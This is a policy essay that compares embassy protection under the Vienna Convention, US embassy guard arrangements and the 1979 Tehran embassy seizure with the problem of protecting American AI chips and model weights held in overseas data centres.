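# Embassy security under the Vienna Convention as a precedent for protecting American AI assets abroad

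## What the Vienna Convention protects, and what American AI assets abroad are

American companies keep some of their most valuable AI assets in data centres abroad. These assets are specialised chips and the model weights loaded onto them, which are the files that make up a trained AI model. The host government controls the local police and makes the laws that apply inside the data centres. Who has to protect the chips and weights, and what happens if the host government wants them?

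Embassies raise much the same problem, and states settled most of it by treaty. The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) puts the main burden on the host state (the "receiving State" in the treaty), which must keep its own agents out of the embassy and protect it against other intruders. The sending state, which the embassy represents, can add its own guards and locks. Nearly every country has joined. *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises* (2025), a draft chapter of a restatement of US law, counts 193 parties as of July 2024. The treaty has bound the United States since November 1972. Whether the same division of labour could work for AI assets depends on what the treaty covers and on what those assets are.

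### Article 22

Article 22 is the core of embassy protection. The first of its three paragraphs makes mission premises, the buildings and land that a diplomatic mission uses, inviolable. Agents of the host state may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission, usually an ambassador, even in an emergency. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 note for the United Nations, adds that this holds even if the mission abuses the protection. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), the UN legal body's text from which the treaty grew, treats even delivering a court summons at the embassy door as an infringement, though the court can send it by post.

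The second paragraph gives the host a "special duty" to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the premises against intrusion or damage, and to prevent disturbance of the mission's peace or harm to its dignity. According to the International Law Commission, "special" means that the host must do more than it does to keep order in general, so an ordinary police patrol of the street is not enough. The duty is one of effort, so a host that took appropriate steps and failed anyway has not broken the treaty. The text does not specify which steps are appropriate against a mob, a bomb or a burglar.

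The third paragraph protects the premises, the property on them and the mission's vehicles from search, requisition, attachment and execution (the last two are court-ordered seizures over a debt). During the drafting, some people thought this unnecessary because any search would already break the first paragraph. The Commission kept it to make clear that a judge's order does not permit entry either. If the mission rents its building, creditors may pursue the landlord if they can do so without entering.

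Even a poor host state can comply with paragraphs 1 and 3 of Article 22, because they require only restraint. Complying with paragraph 2 takes police, and a state may have too few or decline to send them.

### Which buildings, papers and messages count

Six other articles bear on whether the arrangement could cover a data centre. Article 1(i) defines mission premises as the buildings, parts of buildings and attached land used for the purposes of the mission, whoever owns them. The Commission's commentary includes the garden and the car park. Mission premises can therefore include a rented floor of an office block, but not a building that the US government owns and uses for something else.

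Article 3 lists the purposes of a diplomatic mission. A mission represents its state, protects the interests of that state and its nationals, negotiates with the host government, reports home on local conditions by lawful means, and promotes friendly relations, including economic and scientific ones. The list is open-ended, but everything on it is the work of one government dealing with another country.

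Under Article 12, a sending state also needs the host's prior express consent for any mission office outside the locality where the mission itself sits. The U.S. Department of State (2025) calls such a site a "branch office" and defines it as an integral part of an embassy at another location in the host state. A government that wanted to label a remote data centre an embassy annex would therefore need the host to agree first.

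Article 24 makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so the protection does not depend on the building. The Commission had in mind, for example, documents that a member of staff is carrying, and it expected the host to stop third parties from violating them as well as not to violate them itself. This comes closer than anything else in the treaty to what an owner of model weights would want, since weights are information and can be stored on any suitable machine. But the article covers only the mission's papers.

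Under Article 27 the host must permit and protect the mission's official communications, including coded messages, and may not open or detain the diplomatic bag. But a mission needs the host's consent to install and use a wireless transmitter. Denza calls this probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 conference. Only technologically advanced states operated transmitters then, and other states feared propaganda broadcasts from premises they could not enter. A committee of the conference voted, against the wishes of all the major states, to also require "proper arrangements" under host law. The full conference dropped those words, which might have implied a right of inspection, but kept the consent requirement. Hosts thus accepted sealed rooms for paper and codes more readily than for powerful equipment, and a data centre contains a large amount of such equipment.

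Under Article 45, if the two states break off relations or the sending state recalls its mission, the host must still respect and protect the mission's premises, property and archives, even in an armed conflict. The sending state may give custody of them to a third state that the host accepts.

### Host territory, and why hosts comply

An embassy is not the territory of the country it represents, though many people believe it is. The U.S. Department of State's *Acquisition of U.S. Citizenship by Birth in the United States* (2009), a chapter of the department's manual, states that a baby born inside a US embassy does not become an American citizen by place of birth, because the premises are not US territory. The department's public page, *What is a U.S. Embassy?*, is less precise. It states that an embassy "belongs to the country it represents", which a reader could easily take for a statement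 about sovereignty.

The belief has roots in the work of Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist who held that ambassadors were, by a legal fiction, outside the host's territory. In 1958 the International Law Commission listed that idea as one of three theories of why diplomats have privileges. The second was that the mission personifies its state, and the third, known as functional necessity, was that a mission cannot do its job without privileges. Where practice gave no clear answer, the Commission followed the third theory while keeping the second in mind. In the treaty's preamble, too, the purpose of the privileges is the efficient performance of a mission's functions.

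A recent arbitration tested whether an embassy counts as the territory of the country it represents. Spentech, a Kenyan company, had a contract to build the United Arab Emirates' embassy in Mogadishu, Somalia. After a payment dispute, it brought a claim under an investment treaty between Kenya and the Emirates, which protected Kenyan investments only "in the territory of" the Emirates. Spentech argued that assets inside the embassy compound met that condition. Völkerrechtsblog's *Is an Embassy “Territory”?* (2026) reports that the tribunal disagreed, because the compound was in Somalia and the Vienna Convention regulates the privileges that missions need without transferring sovereignty.

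Treating a data centre like an embassy would therefore not make it "American soil", because an embassy's land stays under host law. The host gives up much of its power to enforce that law on the premises. The functional basis of embassy privileges also limits them, because each one needs a diplomatic purpose to justify it.

Denza gives much weight to reciprocity in explaining why hosts comply. Every state both sends and hosts missions, so a state that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own at risk. The United States has had fewer legal remedies since 2018, when it left the optional protocol under which the International Court of Justice could hear disputes about the Convention. Reciprocity looks weaker for data centres, since a host with no comparable facilities in the United States has nothing of the same kind to lose.

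### Weights and compute

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. This hardware, called compute, consists of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers use it to train models and then to run them for users (inference).

Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and the weights are the end product. A thief who copies them avoids that expense. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, notes that a competitor can reuse, adapt or sell access to a stolen copy at negligible extra cost.

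Copying model weights leaves the owner's original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that is less reassuring than it would be for physical goods. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and says some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, are likely to take years.

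Guarding the building only partly protects a model's weights. Even the best hardware enclaves, the sealed areas of a processor meant to keep data secret from the machine's operator, depend on dozens of components, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. Inference adds to the risk. Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, whereas *CloakLM* describes developers serving users from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, using the same weights for millions of requests.

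Chips are more familiar to guard because they are physical goods, often in bulky installations. A stolen chip leaves an empty slot, and the owner can buy a replacement if the manufacturer has any to sell. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that smugglers can carry standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

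An attacker can stop the work without touching the chips. Knocking out the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings, and much of that equipment is difficult to hide. The host country may not need to break in, because its law may let it compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates.

The embassy rules would protect against some of these dangers better than others. A ban on search and requisition would address a host that wanted to take the chips. Police protection would help against a crowd or a saboteur at the substation. A promise to keep agents out of the building does very little to stop somebody from copying the weights over a network. The rule on archives, even if it applied, would give the owner only a legal complaint, and only after the owner discovered the copy.

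### Why the hardware is abroad

Electricity is one reason. Large AI data centres often need gigawatts, and in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years, although Brookings rates the country among the fastest in the world at getting power to new sites. Equipment is also scarce. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, a September 2026 analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid components could lengthen the wait.

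Data centre permits are getting harder to obtain, largely because local residents object. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and an Annenberg survey in which local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Some counties already have moratoriums on construction, and several state legislatures are considering their own. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that companies may look to Latin America for a more accommodating environment.

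Money is another reason. Several leading AI developers rely on private capital, and Gulf governments have used their sovereign wealth funds to invest in AI infrastructure while also offering cheap energy and easy siting rules. The last reason is distance. Running inference close to users gets answers to them sooner and uses less bandwidth. Location matters far less for training.

These motives lead companies to place different assets abroad. To be near users, they put the weights of finished models in many countries, some of them close allies. Cheap power and foreign capital could concentrate very large clusters, possibly including those that train the next models, in a few countries. Brookings worries that this concentration would give host countries leverage in a dispute, because such facilities are so expensive to move.

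### Private property falls outside Article 22

Article 22 does not cover most of these assets, which belong to companies and serve paying customers. The obstacle is their use, since Article 1(i) disregards ownership. Selling computing time is not a function of a diplomatic mission, and the Convention forbids a mission to use its premises in ways incompatible with its functions, so moving the servers into an embassy would not help.

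Article 3 lets a mission protect the interests of its country's nationals, so an ambassador may take up an American cloud company's complaint with the host government. It does not make the company's building part of the embassy. A private data centre is further removed from diplomacy than a state trade mission, and the International Law Commission did not deal even with governments' own commercial representation, apart from embassies' commercial attachés, because bilateral agreements usually governed it.

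A government's own servers, such as those Estonia keeps in Luxembourg, come closer to what the Convention protects, though a court would still have to decide whether they serve the purposes of a mission. By default, a host country owes a private company only the lesser duty to protect foreign investors' property, which was the duty at issue when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026. Washington would have to negotiate with the host to get more protection for an American data centre.

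## An ordinary US embassy: host police, local guards, Marines and Diplomatic Security agents

An American embassy has the treaty protection that a private data centre lacks. But host governments have sometimes been unable to defend US missions, or not fully committed to doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securing U.S. Diplomatic Facilities and Personnel Abroad* (2014). The report cites a count of 521 attacks on US embassies, consulates and diplomatic staff in 92 countries between 1970 and 2012. The State Department therefore adds its own guards, walls and agents to whatever the host provides.

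A 1986 law makes the Secretary of State responsible for embassy security, and the Secretary has delegated it to the department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security. At most missions, one of the bureau's agents serves as Regional Security Officer. This officer advises the ambassador on security, runs the guard force and deals with the host country's police.

The working rules for guards are in the department's Local Guard Handbook, which dates from 2001. The department has since revised parts of it, including the introductory chapter, *Local Guard Program* (2006), so current practice may differ in detail.

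### The street and the wall

The host country's police or soldiers guard the street, and the host decides how many to send and what weapons they carry. An embassy has no police powers, so it depends on them to disperse a crowd, make arrests or fight off a large attack. The State Department handbook chapter *Types of Local Guard Programs* (2001) requires each post to find out how quickly local forces respond and decide whether that is fast enough. The Regional Security Officer should also know how many officers the host assigns, where they stand, who supervises them and which hours they cover.

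At some dangerous posts, the United States helps the host country respond faster. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes a programme, begun after the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, that supports quick-reaction teams of host-country police. The teams are on call around the clock and can reach a US mission within minutes. The journal reports that the team in Bamako, Mali, has 62 officers from the country's National Guard. They remain Malian officers and have the power to enforce the law in Mali, while American guards have no such power.

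Local guards stand at the gates and along the perimeter. Most work for a private security company under contract to the embassy. Their job is to protect people, buildings and equipment from violence and theft. The State Department's *Program Design and Approval* (2001) lists their tasks, which include screening visitors, searching vehicles, patrolling the perimeter on foot and answering alarms by car. At some posts they also guard the homes of embassy staff.

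According to the handbook, the guards provide an initial barrier and an early alert, and are expected to resist an attack but not to defeat a determined one by themselves. Under the State Department's *General and Post Orders (Samples)* (2001), a guard who detects an intrusion at the inspection post secures the gates, alerts the Marine on duty and the Regional Security Officer, and prepares to withdraw to a fall-back position. The purpose is to gain time. If the police need fifteen minutes to arrive, the guards, walls and doors have to keep attackers away from the staff for that long.

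Many embassies also have a surveillance detection team, which can give warning well before an attack. Its members wear ordinary clothes and look for people studying the building. Under the sample orders, they are to note the licence plates of cars that pass unusually slowly or fast, photograph suspicious behaviour, and get to know local shopkeepers, who may notice strangers. Host forces will not normally meet the US requirements for this work, according to the handbook, but the host must agree before the team starts.

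The guards stand outside a wall, and open ground separates the wall from the embassy building. According to the State Department (2006), a newly acquired embassy building must stand at least 100 feet (about 30 metres) from the edge of its property. This distance weakens the blast from a bomb at the wall and gives people inside a little longer to react to someone who has climbed over. The same rules require nearly all US government staff at a post to work on a single site, which leaves fewer perimeters to defend.

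The department has not always applied its building standards consistently. In 2014 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the department had classed one building as a warehouse although it contained offices and should have met stricter standards. Some standards took more than eight years to update, and two sets conflicted on whether medium-threat posts needed perimeter walls that could stop a vehicle.

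### The gates

A car enters an embassy through two gates that are never open at once, so a car bomb that reached the outer gate would still have to get through the inner one. In the sample orders, the guard first identifies the vehicle, then opens the outer gate and lowers a steel barrier in the road. The guard opens the inner gate only after closing the outer one, searching the vehicle and checking the identity card of everyone in it.

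Visitors on foot pass through a metal detector while the guards inspect or X-ray their bags. Guards may not touch visitors or ask them to take off clothing. They seize weapons and hold other forbidden items until the owner leaves. The forbidden items include cameras, recorders and other electronic devices, so even the contract guards do a little to protect information.

They also check what leaves the compound. Under the sample orders, local employees taking out US government property need a memorandum signed by an American supervisor, and the guard keeps the memorandum. A data centre could use the same procedure for chips, though not for model weights.

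The guards' orders also show how an embassy enforces the rule that host agents need consent to enter. In an emergency, guards usually need authorisation from the Regional Security Officer or the Marine on duty to call the police, although a guard at the pedestrian gate may summon an officer whom the local police have assigned to the embassy. Firefighters also need permission from the Regional Security Officer or the Marine to come through the gate. Someone with authority to consent therefore has to be available at all hours.

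### Marines, agents and cleared rooms

Inside the building, American personnel take over. The State Department's *Marine Security Guards* gives the Marines' primary mission as protecting US citizens and property and preventing the compromise of classified information. The Marines control access within the embassy, watch the cameras and fire alarms, and inspect offices to check that staff have secured classified papers. They also handle the post's emergency communications, so the local guards report to them first.

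The State Department's *Marine Security Guard (MSG) Program* (2004) places Marines at an embassy under the direct operational control of the diplomat who heads the mission, in accordance with a 1967 agreement between the State and Defense departments.

Marine detachments are small. An expansion that Congress and President Obama approved after Benghazi brought the total to about 2,450 Marines at more than 150 posts. Each of these posts has an average of 16 or fewer Marines, who work in shifts. Many other posts have none. A detachment can hold a door or lock away documents while help comes, but could not defend a whole compound against a large force for long.

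Washington can send reinforcements. After Benghazi the Marine Corps created an augmentation unit at Quantico, Virginia, which reinforces detachments before a crisis or when threats increase, according to the Marine Corps Embassy Security Group's *What is MSG Duty*. Diplomatic Security has mobile teams that train local guards and help with evacuations. In extreme cases a regional military commander can send combat-equipped Marines from another unit. All of these units have to travel, so even the fastest may arrive after an attack is over.

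The innermost layer consists of controlled access areas, where Americans handle classified material. Working there requires a US security clearance. Under State Department (2004) rules, even American officials on a temporary visit cannot enter unescorted until the post has received confirmation of their clearance. Host police and uncleared local guards have no role inside.

During construction, local workers may have to build rooms they will later be unable to enter. The State Department's *Determining Required Security Measures* (2003) assigns a site security manager to major projects and provides for extra guards where local workers have only limited clearance. Cleared American guards may monitor the local guards at the site but have no authority to discipline them.

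One official, the Regional Security Officer, writes the local guards' orders, works with the Marines and negotiates with the police outside. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service counted about 2,000 Diplomatic Security agents, of whom nearly 800 worked in security offices at more than 250 posts abroad. That is about three agents per post, so most of their work is managing other people's guards.

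### Setting up a guard force

Every local guard programme starts from the host's duty under the Vienna Convention. According to the State Department's *Creating a Local Guard Program (LGP)* (2001), a programme's size depends mainly on how much help the host gives and how dangerous the post is. In the 2001 system, analysts in Washington rated each post's threat level as low, medium, high or critical, taking account of political violence, terrorism and crime. The Regional Security Officer then listed the people and buildings that needed protection and decided where guards should stand and for how many hours.

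The post must first try to get guards from the host government. If the host cannot provide enough, the preferred alternative is a contract with a professional security company, which is how most programmes work. Under the handbook, the post may employ guards directly only if neither option is feasible, for instance because the host has banned private security companies, or if the post can show that direct employment would cost less and Washington agrees.

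The State Department wants the host's police in the street, but it would rather not have them decide who and what may enter the embassy. A post should use host forces for controlling access to buildings and inspecting incoming items only if it can get neither contract guards nor direct employees.

Before creating a guard force, the post must formally notify the host government and explain the threat, though it may raise the matter informally first. It can skip the formal notice for guards who work only inside the compound, such as those operating a metal detector in the lobby. The post sends the host's formal reply to Washington with its request for approval. It should then keep the host informed of how many guards it has and what they do, because in some countries the force is large enough to worry the authorities.

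If the host agrees to supply guards, the two sides may sign a written memorandum after the post clears the final draft with Washington. US policy is that the host alone is liable for what its forces do or fail to do, and the memorandum should include this term. The embassy has limited control over host guards, but it does not expect to pay if one of them shoots a passer-by.

The handbook allows posts to pay host police a stipend or provide food and shelter where local custom or circumstances require it. Under the State Department's *Program Equipment* (2001), posts can also buy supplies for host forces that lack them, though they generally do not give those forces vehicles or weapons.

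The embassy has more control over guards supplied by a contractor. It can specify their number, hours, training and equipment, and it can have a guard removed for disobeying orders. The guards may be locals working for an American company. US companies bidding for these contracts receive a 10% price preference under the State Department's *Special requirements for the acquisition of local guard services overseas*.

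### Who may carry a gun

Whether a contract guard can carry a firearm depends largely on host-country law. According to the handbook, many countries are sensitive about anyone but their own police and soldiers having weapons, and some effectively ban armed private guards. Others limit the type, calibre or number of weapons, or the amount of ammunition. The State Department cannot impose a worldwide standard, so each post has to research and record the local rules.

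Even where the law permits guns, the Regional Security Officer must justify them. The ambassador has to approve a policy on armed guards, and someone must arrange licences and training. The post also has to settle who will be liable if a guard kills or injures a person or damages property. A contractor normally supplies and owns the weapons. Under the State Department's *Firearms* (2001), the Regional Security Officer must document that the contractor obtained and stores them legally. Rifles and submachine guns are normally only for the Regional Security Officer and bodyguards.

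The sample orders strictly limit when an armed guard may use force. A guard may use a baton only after all nonviolent efforts have failed, and only to protect someone from actual bodily harm. Deadly force is a last resort for saving the life of the guard or another person at the post. Nothing in these orders lets a guard shoot someone merely for carrying off equipment. A company that wanted armed guards to stop the theft of AI chips would need more permissive rules than the embassy's, and the host country would have to allow them.

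Marines and Diplomatic Security agents carry weapons on a different legal basis, because they are US officials serving at the mission. The Vienna Convention has no article on guards' weapons. Its Article 37 gives a mission's administrative and technical staff immunity from criminal prosecution, so the host could not prosecute a Marine it had accepted in that category for having a rifle in the embassy. But Article 41 obliges people with such immunities to respect local law, and the host can stop accepting any member of the mission's staff. In practice, the Americans' ability to carry weapons depends on the host's tolerance as well as on immunity, which private guards at a data centre would not have.

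### Numbers and costs

Contractors make up most of Diplomatic Security's workforce. The Congressional Research Service put the bureau's total staff at more than 34,000 in 2014 and used a proportion published by congressional auditors in 2009 to estimate that roughly 90% were contractors. It put the number of US diplomatic facilities at about 285. The State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) refers to hundreds of facilities and says the bureau protects more than 70,000 US government personnel, who work for over 25 agencies.

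FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, reports that the department's inspector general counted 105 local guard contracts worth $2 billion. Each contracting officer handled eight of them on average.

The main budget line is Worldwide Security Protection. The department estimates it at $3.81 billion for 2025 and $3.76 billion for 2026. For 2027 it requested $4.14 billion, a figure also given in the White House's *Department of State and Other International Programs* (2026). A House bill set a ceiling of $4.16 billion. The money pays for cybersecurity, emergency medicine and crisis planning as well as guards and agents, so dividing it by the number of embassies would overstate the cost of guarding one.

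The department funds walls and doors partly from a separate construction account, for which it requested another $1.1 billion in security upgrades for 2027. The two requests total about $5.2 billion. In 2014 the Congressional Research Service put the department's total security request for 2015 at about $4.76 billion, so the requested amount has grown by about a tenth in twelve years, before adjusting for inflation.

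Iraq alone accounts for $558 million of the 2027 request, or about 13% of Worldwide Security Protection. The request also includes $45.8 million for operations in Syria and $44.5 million for Libya. Another $57 million would expand the department's drone programmes and its defences against hostile drones, which perimeter walls and guards with batons cannot stop.

The US embassy in Kabul was in a war zone and so not typical, but it shows how large a contract force can become when the United States has to supply protection that a functioning host would normally provide. The State Department's contract with the security company Aegis required 933 workers, including 880 on ordinary guard duty. By February 2014 the department had spent about $224 million on it, according to POGO's *Audit Faults State Dept's Kabul Embassy Security Management* (2014).

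### What auditors found

The arrangement depends on thousands of people whom the embassy did not recruit, and the State Department's inspector general (OIG) has repeatedly found weaknesses in how the department checks them. The Washington Examiner's *Probe exposes sloppy management by security firm guarding U.S. Embassy in Kabul* reports that the contractors there could not show they had properly vetted their guards. Some guards appeared to lack security clearances, and others seemed to have been absent during hours the government paid for.

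Background checks can be difficult even for a careful contractor. The State Department OIG's *Audit of contractor compliance with the Department of State oversight* (2014) examined vetting at several contractors. Much of the published text is redacted, but one public recommendation is that guard contracts should take account of local privacy laws and practical limits on vetting, and provide for alternative checks. Host law can therefore restrict what an embassy learns about its own guards. The same would be true of a company hiring guards or technicians for a data centre.

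Supervision has been uneven too. In a later audit, the State Department OIG found that some assistant Regional Security Officers had not documented how well the guards performed or kept complete contract files. Without those records, the government may be unable to prove that a contractor broke the contract and may pay for poor service. FedScoop reports that contracting officers struggled to complete performance assessments because of their workload.

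In the separate programme that supplies guards and bodyguards in dangerous places, Diplomatic Security found faults in the quality, oversight and cost of the training that security companies gave their own staff. In 2021 the State Department hired another company to do the initial training, and its Office of Inspector General has since audited that contract.

These audits concern records and procedures more than break-ins, so they do not show that local guards usually fail. The State Department (2001) notes many cases of guards willing to risk injury to protect US staff and buildings. But poor vetting matters most where an insider could do serious harm, and the embassy limits that risk mainly by keeping contract guards away from its secrets. According to the U.S. Code's *Diplomatic Security Program*, Congress also made money available in 2017 for US government employees or American contractors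 to strengthen oversight of the guards at one critical post.

### Why hosts cooperate

Reciprocity encourages hosts to comply with the Convention, because the United States protects their diplomats in Washington in return. It provides foreign missions with ordinary protection and selected diplomats with bodyguards. The U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Secretary of State* makes the Secretary responsible for foreign missions in the United States as well as American missions abroad. The State Department requested $30.9 million to protect foreign missions and officials in 2027, the same amount as in each of the two previous years.

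Reciprocity also limits what American diplomats can ask for. If an embassy requests extra guards, the host may request the same for its own embassy in Washington, so the handbook requires posts to consider this before they approach the host. If a post sees any sign of a reciprocal request, it must send the details and the ambassador's recommendations to Diplomatic Security and the Office of Foreign Missions, which deals with foreign embassies in the United States. Washington then decides each case separately.

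If a host government withdraws the police from outside the US embassy, the United States may reconsider the police protection it gives that government's embassy. This gives the host government an incentive to keep its police in place, but the incentive is weaker if it has few diplomats in the United States or no longer values the relationship.

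## Tehran, 1979: a host state that could protect the embassy and did not

In Iran, the usual reasons for a host to protect an embassy lost their force within a year. The Shah, Iran's American-backed monarch, left in January 1979, and a revolutionary government took over under the religious leader Ayatollah Khomeini. In February its forces rescued the US embassy in Tehran from an armed attack. In November they let another attack succeed, and the militants held 52 Americans until January 1981.

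The main legal account is the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment in *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran*, a case the United States brought against Iran. Iran sent the Court two letters but did not appear, so the judges relied mostly on American submissions, official statements and news reports. They found this material consistent, and Iran had not disputed it.

### When Iran did protect the embassy

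At about 10:45 a.m. on 14 February 1979, an armed group seized the embassy and captured the 70 people inside, including the ambassador. Two people associated with the embassy staff died. The embassy called for help, and at about noon Deputy Prime Minister Yazdi arrived with a police officer and a contingent of Revolutionary Guards, the new regime's armed force. They ended the attack and returned the compound to the Americans. Prime Minister Bazargan later sent his regrets, offered to pay for the damage and said he had made arrangements to prevent another attack.

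The February rescue was incomplete. HistoryNet reports that the attackers wounded, abducted and tortured a Marine guard, who was not released for another week. The CIA's *Iran* (1981), a research paper on the later seizure, says the February attack set a precedent by showing that a group could attack the embassy with relative impunity.

In October President Carter agreed to admit the Shah to the United States for medical treatment. American officials expected anger in Tehran. On 21 and 22 October the chargé d'affaires (the diplomat who runs an embassy that has no ambassador) asked for assurances that Iran would protect the embassy, and Yazdi, by then foreign minister, gave them both times. On 31 October the commander of the national police told the embassy's security officer that the police had orders to provide full protection.

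The police kept that promise the next day, when about 5,000 demonstrators marched outside the embassy and nobody broke in. Iran had posted only its normal guard of 10 to 15 policemen, with some Revolutionary Guards nearby, but the chief of police came in person and a radio announcement told people to stay away. A small force was enough when the authorities visibly supported it, at least against a crowd that made no determined attempt to enter.

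### The assault of 4 November

On 4 November a crowd of about 3,000 demonstrated at the embassy. At about 10:30, several hundred militants, many of them students, overran the compound. The Iranian guards reportedly disappeared. In any case, the International Court of Justice found that they made no apparent effort to stop the attack.

The militants forced their way into the ground floor of the chancery, the main office building, and the staff retreated upstairs behind steel doors. Daugherty, a CIA officer on his first posting, explains in *A First Tour Like No Other* that the plan was to wait there until Iranian police or soldiers arrived. The militants tried to set fire to the building and to cut through the steel with a torch. They reached the upper floor more than two hours after the attack began and took the main vault an hour later.

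Throughout the assault, the embassy telephoned the Foreign Ministry for help. The chargé, Bruce Laingen, was at the ministry that morning and appealed to officials and to the prime minister's office, while Washington asked Iran's chargé to intervene. No Iranian force came in time. The Revolutionary Guards who eventually arrived thought their job was to keep both the hostages and the militant students safe, and they left the students in control.

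The defenders held out for about three hours by Daugherty's account and nearly five by the CIA paper's. Daugherty remembers intruders crossing the wall at about 9:30 and the staff on the upper floor surrendering at 12:20. According to the paper, the militants entered the compound shortly after 10:00 and the chancery at about noon, and had captured the whole staff by 15:00.

Neither of the last two doors gave way, according to the two CIA officers who were behind them. A US security officer had gone out to reason with the crowd, and the militants captured him, brought him to the steel door and threatened to shoot him. Laingen, still on the telephone from the ministry, told the staff to surrender, and they opened the door. *Iran, A Protracted Stay, 1979–81* (Ahern, 2023) describes a similar decision in the communications centre on the same floor. Ahern, who headed the CIA station, had told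 the Marines not to start a firefight because he expected it to provoke a bloodier attack. Once he was sure the militants would get in, he checked that his staff had disabled the encryption equipment, then opened the door himself. The doors had delayed the militants as intended, but no rescue was on the way, so the people inside had little reason to hold out.

### Shredded files and full safes

The CIA station should have had enough time to destroy its papers, because its rules allowed it to keep no more than it could destroy in 30 minutes. But its main tool, a disintegrator meant to reduce paper to powder, broke down after about a third of the files, by Ahern's estimate. The staff put the rest through an ordinary shredder that cut paper into strips.

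Daugherty thought about burning the strips but left them in a pile on the vault floor because he expected the authorities to disperse the crowd within a few hours. A sign in the vault said the room was secure against forced entry for 30 minutes. Ahern and his assistant also overlooked an envelope containing his quarterly report to headquarters.

Most of the embassy's paper was outside the CIA station. The political section alone had more than 24 safe drawers of files, and the militants recovered its classified material intact, along with that of the US military mission. Staff had to abandon the sensitive files of the defence attaché and the economic section when they went upstairs. The embassy had sent many files to Frankfurt after the February attack, including over 30 safe drawers from the attaché's office. They were back in Tehran by mid-July because Washington expected better relations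 and had improved the building's security. Returning them probably exposed more secrets than the machine's failure did.

The militants had students reassemble the strips. Cabinet's *Artist Project / Narrative of Sdurn* (2003) reports that Iranian carpet weavers helped them, and that the group translated and published the captured documents over ten years in 77 volumes. The Iranian government's part in this is unclear. The Harvard Crimson's *Iranian Documents* attributed the first 12 volumes to the government in 1982, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Purported U.S. Secrets on Sale*, an official at Iran's UN mission denied any involvement. According to Iran International, US sources have authenticated most of the documents.

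Much of the harm fell on Iranians. The embassy's old files made it possible to list everyone who had visited officially in the previous 25 years, and Daugherty writes that militants accused hundreds of them of espionage. Iran later executed one of Ahern's sources, a newspaper reporter. The shredded file on him did not contain his real name, but Ahern still fears it revealed his identity.

A company could destroy model weights much faster than an embassy can destroy paper. If the weights are stored encrypted, staff can delete the key and cut power to the machines running the model. The company would have other copies at home, so a false alarm would interrupt service but would not destroy its only copy of the model. Staff should therefore be more willing to act early than Daugherty was. But if a thief worked over a network, staff would not have the warning that a crowd at the gate provides.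 Deleting the key would also leave the chips working, so whoever captured them could load a different model.

### How the Court assigned responsibility

The International Court of Justice divided the events into two phases and found that the first, the militants' attack on the embassy, was not initially an act of the Iranian state. The militants held no official position, and the judges did not have enough evidence that any Iranian authority had told them to attack. Khomeini had called on students to expand their "attacks" on the United States, but the Court thought it would be going too far to read this as an order to seize the embassy.

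Iran had nevertheless broken the Vienna Convention by doing nothing. It had taken none of the steps that Article 22(2) requires against intruders, and the Court also found that it had failed to protect the mission's archives, communications and staff. Paragraph 68 of the judgment contains four findings about the Iranian authorities on 4 November:

- They were fully aware that the treaties obliged them to protect the embassy.
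- They were fully aware, from the embassy's appeals, that they needed to act urgently.
- They had the means to do so.
- They completely failed to do so.

The judges' findings about Iran's conduct also indicate what a state would need to prove in a similar case. Because the duty is to make an effort to protect the embassy, a host that had no warning or no forces to send would have a better defence than Iran had.

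The Court cited other occasions to show that Iran had the means to protect the American embassy. Iranian forces had ended the February attack within hours and protected the embassy on 1 November. The day after the seizure, a group invaded the British embassy but held it only briefly. On 6 November militants occupied an Iraqi consulate and left on Khomeini's instructions. Iran also protected the Soviet embassy from a large mob on 1 January 1980. The Court concluded that Iran's failure to protect the American embassy was due to more than negligence or a lack of means.

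The second phase began when Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure. The law required them to remove the militants, return the embassy and offer reparation. Instead, Yazdi announced on 5 November that the government supported the seizure. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the Shah and his property. According to the Court, this approval turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state and the militants into its agents. Iran was now also violating the first and third paragraphs of Article 22, which forbid the host's agents to enter or search an embassy without consent.

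Two of the hostages were private American citizens with no diplomatic status. The Court held that Iran had breached a separate duty to them under a 1955 treaty, in which Iran and the United States promised each other's nationals "the most constant protection and security". Many investment treaties use similar words for the lesser duty a host state owes foreign investors.

### Whether Iran really had the means

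The CIA paper complicates the Court's third finding. It describes Bazargan's government as too weak to challenge the militants. In October demonstrators had ignored its ban on unauthorised marches, and no one had evicted students who seized hotels. Bazargan himself called his government a "knife without a blade". The paper concludes that the government had no advance warning of the seizure, and that the local police may well have made their own deal with the militants. Once Khomeini publicly backed the occupation, it was virtually impossible to end it without his order. Bazargan's government fell within two days.

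None of this excuses Iran in law, because a state is responsible for all its authorities, and Khomeini had shown at the Iraqi consulate that he could get occupiers removed from a building. But it does mean that the ministers who promised protection in October were not the people who decided in November whether to provide it. A data centre could face the same problem if the ministry that promised to protect it did not control the police or soldiers nearby.

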